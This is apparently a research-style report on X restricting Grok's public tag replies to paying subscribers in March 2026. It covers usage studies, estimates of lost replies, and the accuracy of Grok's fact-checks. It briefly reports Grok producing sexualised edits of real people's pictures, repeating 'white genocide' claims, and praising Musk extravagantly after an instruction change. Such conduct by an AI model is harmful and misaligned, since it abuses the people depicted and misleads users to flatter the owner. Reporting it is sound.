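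The paywall was the main safeguard on the tag for only five days. On 14 January the company said it had taken technical measures to stop the @grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block applied to all X users, including premium subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The company would not have needed to block subscribers too if charging for the feature had solved the problem.

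X was still working on image abuse in March. *X lets some users limit modification to their images with Grok AI* (Shrivastava, 2026) describes a new setting in the iPhone app that let users block Grok from changing a picture they were uploading. In tests by the technology site The Verge, the setting stopped only edits requested by tagging the chatbot, and other ways to edit the same picture still worked. X had not announced the setting, which was hard to find and did not seem to cover pictures already posted.

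Shrivastava's article appeared on 10 March, two days before X restricted written answers. The timing is weak evidence that both changes belonged to one effort to control what people did with the tag, because they treated subscribers differently. The setting also stopped Premium subscribers from editing a protected picture through the tag. X evidently recognised that subscribers can misuse Grok too, and it gave users a narrow tool to deal with that. The later restriction did nothing about misuse by subscribers. It also closed no route to image editing, because non-paying users had been unable to request images through the tag since January.

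### Whether payment deters misuse of text replies

Landymore suggests that Musk may have wanted to rein in the chatbot, and cites the January limit as a precedent. He also recalls some of Grok's worst public replies. It suddenly began repeating conspiracy theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa, and at other times told users that Musk was a better role model than Jesus. A company about to sell shares would want fewer such episodes.

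A paywall is a poor way to prevent bad answers, because subscribers' questions go to the same model under the same standing instructions, and Grok posts the answers just as publicly. If Grok tends to repeat a conspiracy theory, it will also repeat it to someone who pays $8 a month. The obvious remedy would be to change the model or its instructions, just as the company blocked the worst image edits for everyone.

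The restriction would still reduce the number of bad replies because fewer people could ask for one. It would also reduce the number of good replies, possibly by more, depending on who pays. Someone who wants to get Grok to write something outrageous and share the result has more reason to subscribe than someone who occasionally wants to check whether a photograph is genuine. MacRumors lists expanded reach for one's own posts among the benefits of a paid plan, so a subscriber who misuses the tag may also have a larger audience than a non-paying user would.

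Payment might discourage people who fear losing their account or being identified. But people who misused Grok to make images took a much greater risk, since some of the requests were probably criminal, yet St. Clair still found verified accounts among those who targeted her. Most misuse of text replies is less serious and carries little legal risk, so a user who goads Grok into insulting somebody is unlikely to worry that X has their card number.

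Automated spam is the one kind of misuse that payment could reduce substantially. Anyone running 1,000 accounts to tag Grok all day would have to pay $8,000 a month for Premium, instead of nothing. Fewer bot requests would also lower X's computing costs. X has treated payment as a rough sign of a genuine user elsewhere. In May 2026 it cut the daily limit for accounts without a subscription from 2,400 posts to 50 original posts and 200 replies, which Social Media Today describes as a measure against bots and spam.

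But X had already made it harder for bots to tag Grok in replies. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026) reports that in February X restricted replies through its API, the interface that lets software post without a person using the app. Software can now reply to a post this way only if the original poster has mentioned or quoted the account it is replying from. A bot on an ordinary developer plan could therefore no longer tag Grok in replies to strangers' posts. The rule did not cover large customers with individual contracts or bots that imitate a person using the app, so some automated tagging probably continued. X publicly described the February rule as a response to spam, but its March notice to people who tagged Grok mentioned only subscriptions.

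## Who tagged Grok and how many lost access

Between 80% and 89% of the people who tagged Grok in 2025 had no check mark on their account, so most of them would have lost access under X's March 2026 rule. X has not published how many people lost access. Based on two studies of tagged requests from 2025, a rough estimate is that the rule cut off just under 2 million Grok replies a week. Nobody seems to have measured the actual drop in replies.

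### Two studies from 2025

Both studies collected Grok's replies first and then traced the requests behind them. Bobek and colleagues searched minute by minute for posts by the @grok account, from the launch of tagging until 28 May 2025. They then retrieved the request behind each reply and the post that the request was about, and dropped incomplete threads and replies by other bots.

Mei and colleagues collected about 500 replies a day from 15 August to 17 November 2025, taking more from busy hours than from quiet ones. Their sample of 41,735 interactions is entirely in English because they wanted to read the threads themselves. They also obtained X's own counts of all posts mentioning @grok and of all Grok replies, in every language. The other study lacks these counts, and any estimate of lost access depends on them.

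| | Bobek and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March–May 2025 | August–November 2025 |
| Requests studied | 169,137, all languages | 41,735, English only |
| Users with a check mark | 11% of those who appear once, 13% of the rest | About 20% |
| Fact-checking requests | 17.8% | 21.7% |
| Median views of a Grok reply | 44 | 20, after 48 hours |

Neither sample includes requests that Grok ignored. Both teams used language models to sort requests by purpose, and each checked at most a few hundred labels against people's judgments. Agreement was good but far from perfect, so differences of a few percentage points between categories mean little.

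### The people who tagged Grok

Most people who tagged Grok were ordinary users who had been on X for some time. Mei and colleagues looked up 31,111 of them and found that half had 184 followers or fewer. Three-quarters had posted more than 1,000 times, and three-quarters had accounts at least 601 days old. They often tagged Grok under posts by much larger accounts, and the posts that opened these conversations had a median of 39,304 views.

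Bobek and colleagues give a very different "median" of around 3,000 followers. However, the same table lists a median of 18.46 likes for people who made a single request, and a median of whole numbers can't be 18.46. These figures are probably averages, and the later study's average is similar, at 2,188 followers.

Among users who had written a description of themselves, the largest groups Mei and colleagues identified were football fans, people who wrote about patriotism and conservatism, and Indian nationalists. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, another chatbot that answered tags on X. People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity.

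About half of all requests were in languages other than English. Bobek and colleagues found that Spanish made up 9.3% of requests, Portuguese 6.8%, Hindi 6.3% and Arabic 5.3%. People in poorer countries may have found it much harder to pay $8 a month to tag Grok, even allowing for local prices, but neither study compares check marks by language.

Grok probably had many more regular users than Bobek and colleagues' findings suggest. In their sample, 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once, and they conclude that adoption was wide but shallow, which would mean that most people lost something they hardly used. But the sample was probably a small part of the total. It contains fewer than two requests for every minute of the study period, while by the autumn Grok was posting an average of 218 replies a minute. The rate in spring was probably lower, but someone who tagged Grok every week could still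 easily appear in the sample only once.

A few accounts used Grok very heavily. One appears 123 times in Mei and colleagues' sample, which covers roughly one in 460 of Grok's English replies over the period. If the sample was random, that account received about 600 replies a day, far more than a person is likely to request by hand. Automated use seems likely, though the sampling may instead have caught a burst of activity.

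### What they asked for

People most often asked Grok for information, which made up 51% of interactions in the later study and 36.6% in the earlier one. For example, they asked it to name a song, identify a brand of T-shirt, or explain where a surname came from. Fact-checking was the second most common request in both studies.

People also often used Grok in arguments. In the later study, users asked Grok to support a point they were making in 18.9% of interactions and debated Grok itself in 13.5%. In one thread, a user repeatedly asked for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of Covid-19, ten at a time, and used the lists to make a political point. In the earlier study, humour made up 9.9% of requests and harassment 0.4%.

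Mei and colleagues also gave each interaction a single "role", based on what the user seemed to expect from Grok.

| Role | What the user wanted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | An answer to a question on almost any subject | 34.6% |
| Advocate | Support for their side of an argument | 19.4% |
| Adversary | An opponent to argue with or correct | 12.2% |
| Truth Arbiter | A ruling on a disputed claim | 11.2% |
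| Creative Partner | Jokes, stories, games and other creative work | 7.4% |
| Platform Guardian | Someone to protect X from falsehoods and abuse | 5.3% |
| Stooge | A target for ridicule, often as a tool of Musk or the media | 5.0% |
| Platform Insider | Information about X and its users | 3.0% |
| Research Subject | Answers about Grok itself | 1.4% |
| Advisor | Advice or an opinion | 0.6% |

Advocate, Adversary and Truth Arbiter, the roles most concerned with disputes, together make up 42.8% of the sample. Mei and colleagues contrast this with private chatbots, which people use much more for writing, learning and looking things up. Grok's role also varied with users' interests. It acted as an Advocate in about 31% of interactions with users whose descriptions were strongly political, and as a Creative Partner in 34% of interactions with people interested in AI and ethics.

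In the earlier sample, debate made up 18.6% of requests from people who appear more than once, compared with 10.3% for people who appear once. Fact-checking made up 15% of requests from the repeat users and 20.2% from the others. This suggests that occasional users, who had the least reason to pay for a subscription, relied on Grok more for checking claims.

### Why the share of fact-checks varies

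Estimates of how often people asked for fact-checks are 7.6% (Renault and colleagues), 17.8% (Bobek and colleagues) and 21.7% (Mei and colleagues). The studies cover different months and languages, but the estimates probably differ mostly because the studies counted different things.

One difference between the studies is that Bobek and colleagues gave each request one label, while Mei and colleagues allowed several. Bobek and colleagues therefore had to put a question that sought both background and verification under one or the other. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 16% of the requests for information were also fact-checks, or about 8% of all interactions. If these had counted only as requests for information, the fact-checking share would have fallen from 21.7% to about 13.5%. Bobek and colleagues' earlier figure of 17.8% lies between the two.

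The table of roles shows the same effect within a single study. When each interaction could have only one role, Grok was a Truth Arbiter in 11.2% of them, about half the share that included a fact-check. A user who asks "is this true?" to win an argument is requesting a fact-check but wants Grok to act as an Advocate.

The 7.6% figure has a different basis. It compares 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests with all interactions with Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. If "all interactions" includes other languages, that alone would lower the share. The researchers also appear to have counted particular ways of asking. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that they counted requests of the "is this true" kind and then added other wordings. (It gives a total of almost 1.4 million, apparently from an earlier version of the study, but the same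 7.6%.)

A search for set phrases can miss most fact-checking requests. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of replies that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". The sample contained 47,899 replies from January and February 2026, which implies about 8,100 a day in total. The 21.7% share found by Mei and colleagues implies about 44,000 answered fact-checking requests a day in English alone. The two studies cover different periods, but not different enough to explain a fivefold gap.

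Some of these requests were also not meant seriously, since many people write "@grok is this true?" to mock a post. Wack and Warren had a language model judge whether the user wanted an answer, and it classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

The broader figures are a better guide to what people lost in March 2026 because they include requests to check whether a photograph was genuine that didn't use one of the standard phrases. By that count, roughly a fifth of the lost replies were probably fact-checks, including some that nobody really needed.

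### Speed and reach

Grok became faster between the launch of tagging and its restriction. The median reply took 2.68 minutes in spring 2025, according to Bobek and colleagues. By early 2026, Wack and Warren measured a median of 59 seconds for fact-checking requests, and half of the replies took between 45 and 75 seconds. In spring 2025, the median request to Grok came more than five hours after the thread had started.

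By then most readers had moved on, which helps explain why few people saw the answers. Half of the replies in the later study had 20 views or fewer after two days, three-quarters had no likes, and 95% had no reposts. The average was 147 views because a few replies reached many more people. The median in the earlier study was 44 views, but Bobek and colleagues do not say how long after posting they measured it, so the later study's lower median does not prove that interest declined.

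The March 2026 limit usually hurt the person asking Grok much more than it hurt other readers. The exceptions were the few threads where a reply would have attracted many readers.

### An estimate of lost access

By the simplest estimate, the new rule would have deprived people without a check mark of 2.1 to 2.2 million Grok replies a week. In autumn 2025, an average of 23,194 posts an hour mentioned @grok, or about 3.9 million a week. If 11% to 13% of those came from people with a check mark, as in the spring sample, about 3.4 to 3.5 million came from people without one. The estimate also assumes the 62% reply rate that Mei and colleagues found.

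Two other figures in the same study suggest a lower number. About 20% of the study's users had a check mark. This share may be more appropriate because these users come from the same months as the counts. But they all wrote in English, while half of the requests were in other languages.

Grok posted an average of 13,088 replies an hour, which is 56% of the average number of mentions, not 62%. The 62% is probably an average of hourly rates, which gives a quiet hour as much weight as a busy one. If Grok answered a smaller share of requests in busy hours, that average would overstate how many it answered.

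| Share of requests from users with a check mark | Requests shut out per week | Answers lost, at a 62% reply rate | Answers lost, from average replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 3.5 million | 2.2 million | 2.0 million |
| 13% | 3.4 million | 2.1 million | 1.9 million |
| 20% | 3.1 million | 1.9 million | 1.8 million |

The last column is the most reliable. Both studies found their users through Grok's replies, so their check-mark figures describe only people who received an answer. The figures apply to all requests only if unanswered requests came from the same mix of people. Non-paying users probably had tighter limits, so Grok may have answered them less often.

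The estimate counts every account with a check mark as having access. A check mark is a better sign of access than of who pays X, because the rule apparently shut out Basic subscribers, who pay but don't get a check mark. Accounts with a check mark through an organisation may not have had access, but they are probably too few to affect the estimate much.

The estimate also applies a share of users to a number of posts. If subscribers tagged Grok more often than other people, their share of requests was larger than their share of users, and fewer answers were lost than estimated. This effect appears small in the spring data. Weighting the users in that sample by how many requests they made gives a subscriber share of about 12%, assuming that repeat users with and without a check mark were equally active.

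The largest uncertainty is how much people used Grok in March 2026. Use varied widely even within 2025. In the week before Mei and colleagues began sampling, users mentioned Grok about 848,000 times a day, or 5.9 million times in the week. There were more than 7.1 million mentions in the last seven days of August, after a marketing video from the @grok account drew 78 million views. The average of 3.9 million a week includes that peak, which means many of the later weeks were quieter.

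Fact-checking requests, at least, seem to have grown by early 2026. The sample in *Fact-check?* implies about 479,000 in two months, slightly more than the 447,083 that Indicator reports for March to September 2025. The searches were not identical, but Indicator's covered a much longer period. Grok also seems to have answered more reliably, as Wack and Warren recovered a reply to at least 75% of the requests. Both findings suggest that the estimate is too low for March 2026. However, X's limits on automated replies, introduced in February, would have lowered the actual number if bots made many of the requests in 2025.

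Some people probably also subscribed to keep the tag, but X's modest subscriber growth that quarter suggests they were too few to change the total much by the end of March. Others could have asked the same question in the Grok tab, so the estimate measures lost public replies rather than unanswered questions.

Mei and colleagues write that "millions of people" call on Grok each week, but they counted posts rather than people. The average week had 3.9 million mentions, and some people made several, so fewer than 3.9 million people must have tagged Grok in an average week. Many more would have tagged it at least once over a whole year than in any single week.

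If X now refuses non-paying users only at times of high demand, as *Fact-check?* reports, the loss is smaller. In August 2025, the six busiest hours of the day, from 16:00 to 22:00 UTC, contained 31% of all mentions. A limit that applied only in those hours would have removed about 600,000 answers a week. The actual hours of the limit are unknown, and a major news event could increase demand at any time.

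### What happened after 12 March

Indicator launched a public tracker of fact-checking requests to Grok on 11 March 2026, the day before X limited Grok's replies to paying subscribers. Mantzarlis (2026) writes in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of users asked Grok for a fact-check every day. The tracker lists the posts that drew the most English-language requests, with the number of requests, a typical Grok reply and any Community Notes. He presents the tracker as a way to find viral misinformation, because a post that many people ask about is often false or newsworthy, whatever Grok answers.

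The tracker was not designed to measure the effect of the rule, though the timing seems ideal. It follows the most-questioned post of each day, and the number of questions that post gets depends heavily on the news, so a quiet news week after 12 March would look much like the effect of the paywall. A total for all posts would be far more useful, but nobody appears to have published one that covers the weeks before and after the change.

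The most promising data come from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of sexualised images that collected 2,039,067 public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. The study capped how many conversations it collected each day, so its data cannot show how far the total fell, and it does not compare the weeks before and after the restriction. But it did save information about the author of each post. If that includes check marks, counting how many of the people who received answers each day had one would show whether X shut out all users without one at the same time, and whether it later let some of them back in.

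Repeating the search behind *Fact-check?* for April 2026 would also find people who tagged Grok and got only the notice, because it looks for requests rather than replies. The number of people tagging Grok might barely change at first, because many would not yet know about the rule. A later fall would show how quickly people gave up.

### How the rule affects research and trackers

Research that starts from Grok's replies now covers a different group of people. If the limit blocks all nonsubscribers, a sample like those of 2025 would lose the 80% to 89% of users who had no check mark, except any who later subscribed. A researcher comparing Grok's use in 2025 and 2026 could mistake the loss of these users for a change in what people wanted to know.

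If subscribers resemble the repeat users in the spring 2025 sample, the share of debates would rise and the share of fact-checks would fall. This is weak evidence, because only 13% of those repeat users had a check mark. Views per reply might also rise, since X gives subscribers' posts more reach. The effect on the political balance is harder to predict. The finding that Republicans made most of the fact-checking requests to Grok dates from when non-paying users could also ask, so it may not hold among subscribers.

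Indicator's tracker has a similar problem because it counts Grok's replies to fact-checking requests. A claim that worries mainly non-paying users can now spread widely without appearing in the tracker, while one that interests subscribers would move up the list even if fewer people doubted it. The notice to non-paying users also seems to have come from the @grok account, so anyone counting that account's replies has to remove the notices first.

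A limit that applies only at busy times may distort the data more than a full block, because the group of people who can ask changes from hour to hour. Non-paying users would drop out during major news events, when false claims spread fastest and a count of doubtful readers is most useful. The tracker might then show fewer requests about a false report during a crisis than about a trivial rumour on a quiet day, even if many more people wanted to check the report.

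## How accurate the replies were and what they did to beliefs

The main study of the accuracy of Grok's public fact-checks found that they agreed with professional fact-checkers almost as often as the professionals agreed with each other. Grok did much worse with new photographs and videos, especially in the first days of a war. Experiments also suggest that people tend to believe a chatbot even when it is wrong. The March 2026 limit therefore removed both useful and harmful answers, and the mix depended on what people were asking about.

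### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

The accuracy figures come from the project behind *@Grok Is This True?*, which has gone through several versions. Lin and Pennycook joined Renault, Mosleh and Rand for the newest, *Fact-checking using AI* (September 2026), which gives a somewhat lower count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to the two bots. The team hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. According to the summary in *Fact-check?*, Grok 3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

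When fact-checkers disagree about a post, any verdict on it will contradict at least one of them. Even a perfect bot could therefore not score 100%, so Grok did not necessarily get 42.1% of the posts wrong.

A simple model gives an idea of how high it could score. Suppose each post has one right verdict out of three: true, false or something in between. Suppose also that each fact-checker independently finds the right one with probability *p*, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two fact-checkers then agree either because both are right or because both make the same mistake:

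*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/2 = 0.593

This gives a *p* of about 0.75, so a bot that was right about every post would agree with a fact-checker only 75% of the time. On the same assumptions, Grok's 57.9% agreement rate means it found the right verdict on about 73% of the posts, two percentage points fewer than a fact-checker.

The model shows why 59.3% is a fairer standard for Grok than 100%, but it is crude because real mistakes are not random. A convincing fake can lead people and bots to agree on the same wrong answer. Some posts also have no single right verdict.

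Fact-checkers probably disagree less about whether a claim is true or false than about how misleading it is. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact rated false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but almost completely on whether it was true. Wack and Warren found a similar pattern when two people read 100 of Grok's replies and recorded the verdict Grok gave in each. The readers agreed on 84% of the replies when they could also choose "mixed" or "declined", and on 99% of the replies that both had classed as true or false.

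Because the sample has only 188 posts, Grok's score has a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points either way, and the small gap between Grok and the fact-checkers may be due to chance. The February 2026 version, which used 100 posts, found a larger and statistically significant gap, with 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% among the fact-checkers. More than half of the narrowing came from the fact-checkers agreeing with each other less often in the new sample, and the rest came from Grok's higher score.

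The replies that people lost in March 2026 may have been more accurate than these figures suggest, because they probably came from a later model. Rand wrote on Bluesky that Grok 4 agreed with fact-checkers 64% of the time when the researchers questioned it through its API instead of using its public replies. The newer model may explain the improvement, but if the researchers asked long after the posts appeared, Grok 4 could also have found reports and fact-checks published after users first tagged the bot.

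In the first version of the study, Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*).

### Perplexity's second opinion and Grok's sources

Wack and Warren's data come from the last full months before X restricted the tag, so they are closer to the replies non-subscribers lost than any data from 2025. Of Grok's clear verdicts on posts, 51.4% were "true". To test whether Grok simply confirmed or denied whatever people asked about, the researchers took 600 requests, 200 each that Grok had answered with "true", "false" or a mixed verdict, and had a Perplexity model with web search judge the same posts.

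Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures exclude the roughly one in nine claims that Perplexity could not settle. Counting those as unconfirmed would lower the rates to about 75% and 71%. Perplexity could settle 167 of the claims to which Grok gave mixed verdicts, and it judged 100 of them accurate, so Grok may have been too cautious about some of them.

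Renault and colleagues found much lower agreement in their February version. The public Grok and Perplexity bots gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both checked, and opposite ratings to 13.6%. For the remaining third, at least one bot gave an intermediate rating. If none of the matching ratings were intermediate, the bots agreed on 79% of the posts that both rated true or false, which is close to Wack and Warren's result. The two studies may therefore differ mainly in how they treat half-true claims.

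Agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. Two models that err independently would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions whether each is right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. Grok and Perplexity also do not err independently, because they were trained on much of the same text and search the same web. If the first articles about an event are mistaken, both may repeat the mistake.

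The Quint describes an argument on X about two Indian states in which Grok and then Perplexity endorsed the same claim. Another user reworded the question and got a different answer from Perplexity, and a more detailed prompt produced an explanation of why the comparison could mislead. Both bots had answered the question as the first users framed it, without identifying that problem.

Readers usually could not check Grok's answers from the replies alone. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of replies named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no support. Grok may have used good sources without naming them. Mantzarlis found that it continued to rely on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged. But a reader who sees only "reports confirm this" cannot tell whether the reports concern the video in question or a different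 event.

### How answers changed beliefs

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when the researchers named the model that wrote the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok, though not to Perplexity. Readers on X always see Grok's name, so the polarised reaction is the more realistic one.

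The same division appears among the people who request fact-checks. Rand reports that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok for a fact-check, and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Users were also about twice as likely to request checks on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and Grok rated Republicans' posts false more often. Grok may therefore have corrected some Republican claims for readers who would have dismissed a newspaper's fact-check. It would be a real loss if those readers could no longer ask, but the experiment did not test this.

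*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's politics matters if it has no famous name. The researchers built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and answered from a left-leaning point of view, and the other did the same on the right. Both began their replies with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cited a fact-checking site where possible.

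The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and then rated their trust again. In the first study, everyone used both chatbots, with four headlines for each chatbot. In the second, participants chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust in points.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
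|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict lowered people's trust in it about as much as a correct verdict raised it. When a headline was false, a wrong verdict raised trust, but by less than a correct verdict lowered it. A verdict of "Unverifiable" usually made people more suspicious of a headline, including true headlines in the first study.

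Based on these averages, trust in true headlines in the first study would rise overall if the chatbot were right just over half the time. It would rise by 0.46 points if the chatbot were right in 75% of cases, and by 0.74 if it were right in 90%. This estimate assumes that people would react to Grok's mistakes as they did to these chatbots' mistakes, and it leaves out "Unverifiable" answers. Even so, a chatbot that is often wrong can be useful on average while misleading many of its users.

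The chatbot's politics made little difference. They mattered only for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant, which gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant. They did not affect how well the chatbots reduced trust in false headlines. Even so, when people could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

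This finding may not conflict with the polarised reaction to Grok, because the two experiments tested different things. The experiment by He and colleagues varied the sources and tone of unknown chatbots, while the one by Renault and colleagues revealed a name that many people associate with Musk. A chatbot's reputation may divide people more than the slant of its answers does.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not generally help people tell true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true, according to He and colleagues. Their own chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, but they had designed them for fact-checking, whereas Grok has to answer every kind of question in a public thread.

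### Personal attacks on people who correct others

Tagging Grok may also protect users from personal attacks when they correct misinformation. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote in their own words with 50 that involved Grok. The corrections concerned election denial, vaccines, climate change, immigration and crime, and claims that mass shootings were staged. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections received at least one personal attack, while none of the 50 who used Grok did.

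The difference is too large to be chance, but with only 50 cases, the true rate of attacks on Grok users could be as high as about 6%. A more serious problem is that Caramancion's Grok group included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than telling someone they are wrong. Each correction also needed at least one reply to qualify, and the criteria do not exclude Grok's own answer, so some tagged requests may have entered the sample without a reply from another person.

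People may direct their anger at the bot instead of the person who tagged it. If so, the restriction took away a safer way for non-paying users to challenge a false claim, even when they could have found the facts themselves. A private answer in the Grok tab doesn't protect them in the same way, because they still have to post the correction. But Caramancion did not assign people to use Grok or write their own corrections, so the comparison cannot show that tagging the bot prevented attacks.

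### Errors in breaking news

Grok's best-documented failures concern war footage. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined roughly 130,000 Grok posts about the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025. Nearly half of them dealt with misinformation or verification.

One AI-generated video, which appeared to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins, drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and invited people to ask Grok, which told him it was likely fabricated. Users tagged Grok about the video 353 times and received 312 answers, which sometimes contradicted each other within the same minute. Some answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok claimed to read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the picture, where the only words were "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

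Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of Grok's answers falsely confirmed the damage in Tel Aviv, and another 3% falsely confirmed damage at a different airport. Grok began citing the note within a minute of the note's first known appearance. Its answers improved, though some still treated the video as real.

Grok also drew wrong conclusions from accurate news reports. When users asked about another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it cited coverage of real strikes by CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN as evidence that the video was genuine. Grok was more consistent about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it said that it could not verify the claim.

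Grok made similar mistakes when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, twelve days before X restricted the tag. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) reports that when users asked about footage of a bombed school in the Iranian town of Minab, Grok attributed it to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and placed pictures of the victims' graves in Jakarta. Grok also told users asking in English that an AI-generated video of falling missiles showed real Iranian strikes on Israel, and told users asking in Arabic that the same video came from Gaza.

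Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what a picture shows partly from the words of the question, rather than examining it as a human investigator would, so a change of language can change the answer. Asking "is this real?" invites it to guess at details that can't be determined from the picture, such as its date and location. He suggested asking it only to describe what is visible.

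These mistakes can lead people to reject genuine evidence. In the summer of 2025, users asked Grok about an Associated Press photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza. DW reports that Grok misidentified her as a Yazidi girl from Iraq, and that many people repeated this to dismiss the picture as a lie. Most Grok replies reach very few readers, but a wrong one can spread much further when users repeat it.

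Mantzarlis says Grok also confidently spread false information about the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025 and the killing of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026. He points out that even X's head of product has publicly corrected Grok. But he thinks Grok may be "more right than wrong at scale".

The British fact-checker Full Fact tested several chatbots in 2026 by asking each a neutral question about a claim just before publishing its own article. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok accounted for 23 of the 33 errors made before publication, alone or with other models, and 20 of those 23 concerned pictures or videos. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated. It tested Grok 4 through the API. OpenAI objected that links to social media posts are not a fair substitute for the images themselves.

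Full Fact's results are another reason not to trust two chatbots just because they agree. Grok and ChatGPT both said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv, and both of them and a Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real.

### "White genocide" and praise for Musk

Some of Grok's worst replies, such as its extravagant praise of Musk, were not caused by missing evidence. Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" after Grok brought up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions in 2025.

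A change to Grok's instructions can distort its answers on any subject at once, while a mistake about one video affects the people who ask about it. If the company fixes the problem quickly, it may barely affect an average over several months. These episodes do not show that Grok's answers always favor its owner's views. Grok rated Republican posts false more often than Democratic ones, and Musk once scolded it for citing Media Matters, a liberal watchdog he has repeatedly sued.

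### Average accuracy and fast-moving news

Grok can do reasonably well on average and still fail badly during a war, mainly because people often ask before the evidence it needs is available. It typically answers within about a minute, while a journalist may need hours to trace a video. Cameron Martel, a misinformation researcher quoted by Glauser, expects chatbots to help most with often-repeated myths and well-debunked conspiracy theories. Models can already learn from or find plenty of reliable writing about those.

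Grok can use fact-checks that others have published. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts how often Grok cited Factnameh, ASL19's own Persian-language fact-checking service. Mentions rose from three on the day before the 2026 war to 147 on its first day and 214 on its second, and reached 560 by the ceasefire on 8 April. In several replies, Grok used Factnameh's findings to identify the Minab footage that it had elsewhere placed in Pakistan. ASL19 looked only at replies that mentioned Factnameh, so the count does not show how often Grok overlooked an available fact-check.

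Full Fact saw the same effect when it repeated its questions after publication. Grok corrected itself about the Ryanair picture and a fake image of burning ambulances, but still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. The age of a claim may help explain why other tests of chatbots disagree. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including Grok, repeated false claims that were spreading online at the time more than 28% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports much better results with narratives up to eight months old.

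Earlier information can also be wrong. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* describes how Grok relied on a proposed Community Note that had never passed the rating process and dated genuine footage of an October 2025 protest to 2017. Two days later, Grok gave the right year.

Grok's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. In Wack and Warren's sample, 89.8% of the answered requests were about a stated fact, and only about 5% were about whether a picture or video was authentic. Their search for set phrases probably missed many questions about pictures, but the true share may still be small. Suppose Grok were right about 75% of ordinary claims but only 40% of new war footage. If footage made up 5% of the questions, Grok's overall accuracy would still be about 73%.

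An average also gives every answer the same weight, even though a wrong reply about an obscure football statistic does little harm and one about a bombed school can help a government or its opponents deny what happened. Mistakes in breaking news come in clusters, because hundreds of people ask about the same video before anyone has checked it.

For the same reason, a limit that applies only at busy times may remove a different mix of answers than a full block would. Non-paying users can still ask about old myths and settled facts on quiet days, and Grok handles those questions fairly well. If the limit takes effect during a major news event, they lose access when Grok's answers are least reliable.

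## What non-paying users could use instead

After March 2026, non-paying users could still check posts for free in several ways, but none matched tagging Grok, which gave a public answer within about a minute on almost any post. The Grok tab is quick, but its answers are private. Community Notes are public and reach far more readers than a typical Grok reply, but X displays them on very few of the posts that people ask Grok about. The notes also tend to appear hours later, and X never displays one to confirm that a post is true.

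### Private answers and other people's questions

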